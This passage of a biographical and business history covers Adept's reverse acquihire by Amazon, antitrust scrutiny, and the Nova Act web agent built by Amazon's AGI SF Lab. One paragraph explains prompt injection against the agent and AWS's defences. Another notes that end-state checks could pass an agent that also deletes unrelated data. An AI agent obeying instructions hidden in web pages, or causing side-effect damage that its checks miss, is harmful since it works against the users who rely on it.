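The distinction matters because the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act requires companies to notify the federal competition authorities before completing acquisitions above a certain size. Mintz's *AI Acquihires Under Fire* (2026) explains that the act applies when a buyer acquires "assets or stock". A company that hires people and licenses software can argue that it has acquired neither, and then the authorities get no notice and no chance to review the deal beforehand.

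One of those authorities, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), was already asking whether Microsoft had avoided the rules in March 2024, when it hired most of Inflection's staff and agreed to pay about $650 million. In July, Reuters' *Exclusive-FTC seeking details on Amazon deal with AI startup Adept, source says* (2024) reported that the FTC had also asked Amazon for details of the Adept deal. This was an informal inquiry, which need not lead to an investigation. CNBC reported that Senator Ron Wyden had cited the deal as an example of technology companies avoiding antitrust scrutiny.

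Amazon and Adept declined to comment on the inquiry. Amazon had earlier said it did not consider the deal an acquisition because it had no interest in owning Adept's business or technology. Albergotti found this plausible. He argued that Amazon mainly wanted the people and could have hired them with large bonuses. But founders who abandon their investors may struggle to raise money again, and the payment solved that problem.

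The argument is harder to accept in full because Prasad's memo told staff that the licensed technology "will accelerate our roadmap" for building agents. Amazon wanted to use Adept's technology, even if it may not have wanted to own it.

Section 7 of the Clayton Act prohibits acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition, including competition that has yet to develop. *Reverse Acquihires and Section 7's Predictive Framework* (2026), from NAAG, the association of US state attorneys general, examines how this might apply to deals like Amazon's with Adept. A startup with few sales may still have the people and research to become a serious rival, and it can lose both while remaining legally independent. But courts consider whether the company could have competed. In *General Dynamics*, the Supreme Court gave little weight to a coal producer's strong sales because the company had little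 coal left that wasn't already promised to buyers.

Adept had talented researchers and a competitive model, but it had no successful commercial product and was struggling to pay for the next round of training. Without Amazon, it might well have sold itself to another large company or run out of money, so the complaint that Amazon removed a competitor is weak here. A stronger complaint is that regulators should have been able to examine those facts before the team moved.

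Nothing public seems to have come of the inquiry by late 2026. The staff report that the FTC published in January 2025 concerned a separate study of cloud companies' partnerships with AI developers (FTC, 2025). A year later the agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said it was "beginning to look very closely" at reverse acquihires and might issue guidance. In February 2026, Senators Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal urged the FTC to investigate these deals. In March its top antitrust official said they appear designed solely to avoid the reporting rules (Koenig, 2026, *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule*). That September, NAAG still treated the legal position as an emerging question and mentioned no case over Adept.

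### Adept without its founders

Zach Brock, the head of engineering, became chief executive, and Tim Weingarten stayed on as head of product. Adept kept its models, its data on how people use software and its tools for operating websites. It planned to sell agents to businesses and to work with partners who would build the agents into their own products.

Adept has left little public record since then. In a 2025 profile, Sramana Mitra could give no valuation or financial figures for the reorganised company. By February 2026, Szot was the only founder still set to remain at Amazon.

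## What did he do at Amazon, and what has happened since he left?

Luan spent about 20 months at Amazon. He joined in mid-2024 as vice president of Autonomy in Rohit Prasad's AGI organization. From December 2024 he also headed a new research lab in San Francisco. The lab's main product was Nova Act, an agent that operates websites.

### A small lab inside Amazon

Amazon announced the AGI SF Lab in a post by Luan and Pieter Abbeel, a robotics researcher who worked with the company as an "Amazon Scholar". The team from Adept formed the lab's core, and Luan and Abbeel wanted to hire "a few dozen" more people. They invited applications from AI specialists, physicists, mathematicians and people in quantitative finance, whatever their experience. The lab later had staff in Boston too, according to CRN's *Amazon AI Lab Head, Nova Act Creator And Former OpenAI Exec Departs*.

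They kept the lab small so that each person would have as much computing power as possible. In contrast, Luan thought Google had spread its chips too thinly at Google Brain.

The lab aimed to develop agents that could act "in the digital and physical worlds". Luan and Abbeel wanted agents to learn from human feedback, correct their own course and work out what a user was trying to achieve. They planned to combine language models with reinforcement learning to make agents better at reasoning and planning. They also planned to work on learned world models, which predict the result of an action, such as a click, before an agent takes it.

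The lab got much further with the digital half of this plan. In 2025, Amazon's *Useful, reliable agents from prototype to production* still listed world models and the physical world among the problems the lab hoped to solve.

### How Nova Act worked

Amazon released a research preview of Nova Act in March 2025. The preview consisted of a model and a toolkit for Python developers. In July, AWS (2025), Amazon's cloud computing business, announced a preview with its own security and storage features. Nova Act became generally available as an AWS service that December.

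When Amazon introduced the preview, it argued that agents still needed constant supervision if users gave them one broad goal. It therefore asked developers to split a job into short commands and put ordinary code between them. To rent a car, for example, a developer might write a script like this:

1. A command tells the model to search for a compact car in Denver on certain dates.
2. A line of code checks that the results show those dates, and repeats the search if they don't.
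3. A second command tells the model to choose the cheapest car. It can include a detailed instruction, such as Amazon's own example, "don't accept the insurance upsell".
4. A third command tells the model to click on the password box. Playwright, a Microsoft tool for controlling browsers, then types the password. VentureBeat's *What you need to know about Amazon Nova Act* points out that the model never sees it.
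5. A last command has the model return the booking number in a fixed format that other software can read.

The checks between commands matter a great deal. If a job takes ten commands and each works 90% of the time, all ten will work in only 35% of attempts. If the code catches every failure and repeats the command once, each command works 99% of the time and the whole job about 90%. This assumes that the second try is independent of the first and that a failed command does no lasting harm, which is reasonable for a search but not for a payment.

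Somebody has to plan Nova Act's jobs in advance, which made it a more modest product than the "universal teammate" Luan had described at Adept.

Within each command, the model worked in a loop like that of ACT-1, Adept's first agent, but used a screenshot of the page instead of a simplified description. According to AWS's *Amazon Nova Act*, the toolkit sent the screenshot to the model with the developer's command. The model wrote out its reasoning and chose an action, a safety filter checked the action, and Playwright carried it out. The toolkit then took another screenshot, and the loop continued until the model judged the task complete. A task could take at most 100 steps.

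### Training on practice websites

At the March preview, Amazon described the model as an early version. It had learned from demonstrations, and Amazon expected reliable agents to also need reinforcement learning in many different environments. Adept had planned something similar in early 2024, and Luan later wrote that the lab had "scaled up the agent training recipes we invented at Adept".

Adept co-founder Kelsey Szot described the lab's training method at an AWS conference in December 2025 (transcribed by Kazuya in *AWS re:Invent 2025*). The lab built hundreds of mock websites with the menus, forms and filters that real sites use. Some imitated travel sites, and others imitated the databases companies use for customer records. Amazon's *Building AI agents that actually work* calls the mock sites "RL gyms" and compares the training to how a chess program improves by playing against itself.

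The lab gave the model a task on one of these sites without telling it which steps to take, then checked only the end result. If the task was to change a customer's address, for instance, the lab would check whether the record held the new address. The model could therefore find ways to complete a task that no person had demonstrated, and because it made many wrong clicks, it could learn to recover from them.

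Practice sites make this kind of learning feasible because mistakes there don't cancel real bookings, and engineers can reset the site and run the same task again. But checking the end result works only if the definition of success is complete. A model that updates the right address but also deletes a note from the customer's file would pass unless the check covered the note.

The lab also collected training data on the parts of web pages that most often confuse agents. Date pickers were a common problem because every site designs them differently. Szot gave another example, a form that needs a moment to load after the user types a postcode.

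### Amazon's published scores

The March 2025 announcement compared Nova Act with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and with CUA, OpenAI's computer-use model. Amazon ran all the tests itself, with 1 as a perfect score.

| Test | What the model had to do | Nova Act | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | OpenAI CUA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenSpot Web Text | Find and use text on the screen | 0.939 | 0.900 | 0.883 |
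| ScreenSpot Web Icon | Find and use icons and other visual items | 0.879 | 0.854 | 0.806 |
| GroundUI Web | Use many kinds of web page elements | 0.805 | 0.825 | 0.823 |

Amazon claimed "best-in-class performance" on benchmarks including GroundUI Web, although Nova Act scored lowest of the three models on that test in Amazon's own figures. The differences between the models were small on all the benchmarks. The benchmarks also tested only single actions, such as setting a font size to 50, so they don't measure whether a model can complete a whole task. Amazon said the best models of the time scored 30% to 60% on whole browser tasks.

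By December 2025 Amazon was reporting results on whole tasks. It announced that Nova Act, now based on a custom version of its Nova 2 Lite model, outperformed other models on WorkArena L1 and both versions of REAL Bench. Szot told the conference that Nova Act had beaten models of similar size, such as Anthropic's Haiku, and the much larger Sonnet.

REAL Bench comes from AGI, Inc., a startup separate from Amazon's lab. AGI, Inc.'s *Introducing REAL Bench* describes it as a "mini-Internet" of near-exact copies of popular websites. Anyone can enter an agent and compete on a public leaderboard. For tasks that change something on a site, the benchmark compares the site's stored data before and after the attempt. When it came out in 2025, the best of the leading models completed only about 41% of the tasks.

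When he left Amazon, Luan wrote that "as the underdog," it was "quite satisfying" to see Nova Act at the top of leaderboards like REAL Bench. The REAL Bench result is his team's best technical evidence, because an outside group designed the test and it measured completed tasks. But the test uses copies of websites and checks their end state, which makes it very similar to the environments in which Nova Act trained. An agent that did well on it might do less well on live sites, which have slow pages and unexpected pop-ups.

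Nova Act's lead in December 2025 also doesn't show how it would rank now. As of late 2026, the strongest general-purpose models often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have largely solved many of the benchmarks that were difficult in 2025.

### Reliability, customers and safety

Luan talked about reliability more than anything else at the launch. He told VentureBeat that you would probably never use an agent again if it deleted your database one time in ten when you asked it to update a record. Szot said at the December conference that an agent that is 50% reliable is "0% useful".

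Amazon's own figure was 90%, but what it measured changed over the year. In March, Nova Act scored above 90% on internal tests of awkward page elements such as drop-down menus. By the limited preview, Amazon claimed at least 90% on complete tasks for its first business customers. In December, AWS promised "over 90% task reliability at scale" in *Build reliable AI agents for UI workflow automation with Amazon Nova Act*.

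Completing a whole task 90% of the time is much harder than choosing a date 90% of the time. Alvee, a health company and customer, was working with Rackspace on an agent that registered people for public benefits, and a single command led to 93 steps. If one wrong step ruined the job, the agent would need to get about 99.9% of its steps right to finish 90% of its jobs. The ability to recover from mistakes lowers that requirement, so it is worth training for.

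But the 90% came from workflows that customers had chosen to deploy, and customers tend not to deploy the ones that fail. That rate also leaves one failure in ten, and a business still has to find those failures, even though most are far less serious than a deleted database. The December release let an agent ask a person to take over or approve its work before it continued.

In his departure post, Luan named Hertz, 1Password and Amazon.com itself as customers. Hertz used Nova Act to test whether people could make, change and cancel reservations on its website. Its software director said in Amazon's announcement that work that had taken weeks now took hours. Testing suits an imperfect agent because an error usually means only that someone has to check the result again. In a more delicate use, 1Password, which stores people's passwords, got a single prompt to work across the login pages of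 hundreds of websites. Within Amazon, the Alexa+ assistant used Nova Act to complete tasks on websites that had no API.

An agent that reads web pages is also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a page for the agent to follow. AWS trained Nova Act to resist such attacks but warned that it could not guarantee success. It advised developers to restrict the agent to approved sites, and it blocked file uploads by default. In AWS's own test, Nova Act refused 96.4% of harmful requests, such as requests to commit fraud.

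In his quoted remarks from the launch, Luan talked about mistakes, not attacks or misuse. But Nova Act did save the kind of written reasoning that the 2025 safety paper he co-wrote was about. Customers could look up any past run and read the model's reasoning beside each screenshot and action.

### "The last missing piece"

Luan called agents "the last missing piece on the path to general intelligence" in GeekWire's *Amazon unveils Nova Act, moving further into the AI agent race*. He told VentureBeat that he wanted "an agent that can do anything you want to do on a computer", which is nearly how he had defined useful AGI at Adept.

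The claim follows fairly directly from that definition, because a model that already writes and reasons well mainly lacks the ability to act. Somebody who expects AGI to make scientific discoveries or learn a new trade from experience would think more is missing. The lab's own plans also suggested that more was missing, since they included world models and better planning. Those could count as parts of a good agent, but then "agents" would cover most of the field's unsolved problems.

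Luan also argued on commercial grounds that Amazon should give developers the parts and see what they built. He called agents "the building block of computing" and said most of the useful agent products did not exist yet. The preview was free, and developers could run the toolkit on any cloud, but only with Amazon's model.

### Departure in February 2026

On 24 February 2026 Luan announced on LinkedIn that he would leave at the end of that week "to cook up something new". He wrote that he could have taken on more areas at Amazon, but "with AGI so close" he had decided to spend all his time "teaching AI systems brand new capabilities". He said he had a bet for what came next but did not say what it was.

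A year earlier he had called agents the last missing piece, and now he wanted to work on new capabilities. It's unclear from the post whether he meant new skills for agents or had changed his mind about what was missing.

Peter DeSantis was already above Luan in Amazon's hierarchy when Luan left, though some reports mistakenly describe him as Luan's replacement. DeSantis, a 27-year Amazon veteran who also oversaw its custom chips and quantum computing, had taken over the wider organization in late 2025, when Prasad left. The confusion probably comes from Luan's post, in which he said the team would "be in great hands" with DeSantis. The change of boss came only about two months before Luan's exit, so it could have influenced him, but he gave no sign of that and thanked both men.

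Three of the five Adept founders who joined Amazon had already gone. GeekWire traced them through their LinkedIn profiles:

| Founder | Time at Amazon | Position in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Erich Elsen | Four months | Principal research scientist at Databricks |
| Augustus Odena | About a year | Research scientist at Meta |
| Maxwell Nye | About a year | Research scientist at Meta |
| David Luan | About 20 months | Leaving for an unnamed project |
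| Kelsey Szot | Still there | AGI team at Amazon |

Amazon still had some of Adept's expertise. Bryan Silverthorn, another recruit from the startup, led research on training the agent models. But Elsen left before the lab opened, and if Amazon did the deal mainly for the founders, as some observers thought, it got fairly little time from most of them.

Luan claimed in his post that Adept's technology and people "now drive computer-use efforts at every major lab". The founders' moves show only that they took their experience from Adept to Amazon, Meta and Databricks. Their job titles do not show whether they still worked on computer use.

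### The end of the lab

The lab continued without him for about five months. It presented work on reinforcement learning at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, in Chakraborty's talk *Amazon Expo*. Amazon closed the lab in the week of 20 July 2026. The Next Web's *Amazon just shut its AGI Lab, and quit a race* attributes the news to The Information and describes the closure as part of wider job cuts in Amazon's AGI organization.

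Amazon confirmed the cuts but did not say how many people lost their jobs. A spokesperson told Millward (2026, *Amazon Confirms AGI Layoffs Ahead Of Q2 Earnings Report*) that large AI models remained "one of the most important things we're working on". The spokesperson said the company was "sharpening our focus on the initiatives that matter most for customers", which meant "eliminating some roles within parts of our AGI organization". The statement did not mention Luan's lab.

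The Next Web read the closure as the clearest sign yet that Amazon had stepped back from the race to build the most capable models. Amazon had put tens of billions of dollars into Anthropic, and its own models were behind. When Amazon launched its Nova 2 family in December 2025, the best version scored 62 on an index of ten benchmarks, against 73 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, according to *Amazon Steps Forward*. DeSantis conceded in June 2026 that Amazon's models were not yet at the frontier on the largest and most demanding tasks. But he also said Amazon wanted to build one of the most capable models on the market, according to *亚马逊AGI团队被曝裁员* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of Reuters and CNBC coverage.

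The lab's closure is weak evidence that Amazon is retreating from frontier models, because the lab's job was to build agents on top of models from Amazon's broader AGI team. Other cuts that week are stronger evidence, since employees who worked on model customization and post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a useful one, reported losing their jobs. A company can cut such teams and still train large models, so a retreat is possible but unproven. It is clearer that Amazon gave up on a separate lab for long-term bets. The lab closed after 19 months, although Luan and Abbeel had promised its teams a "long-term commitment" to risky research.

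### Since February 2026

As of December 2026, there were no reliable reports that Luan had taken a new post, started a company or raised funding. In July, GeekWire's page of stories about him had nothing on what he was doing next. The page included an article on Primitive Labs, a startup that builds agents to stand in for a company's customers. Former colleagues from Amazon's AGI group and AWS founded it, but GeekWire's summary does not list Luan among the founders.
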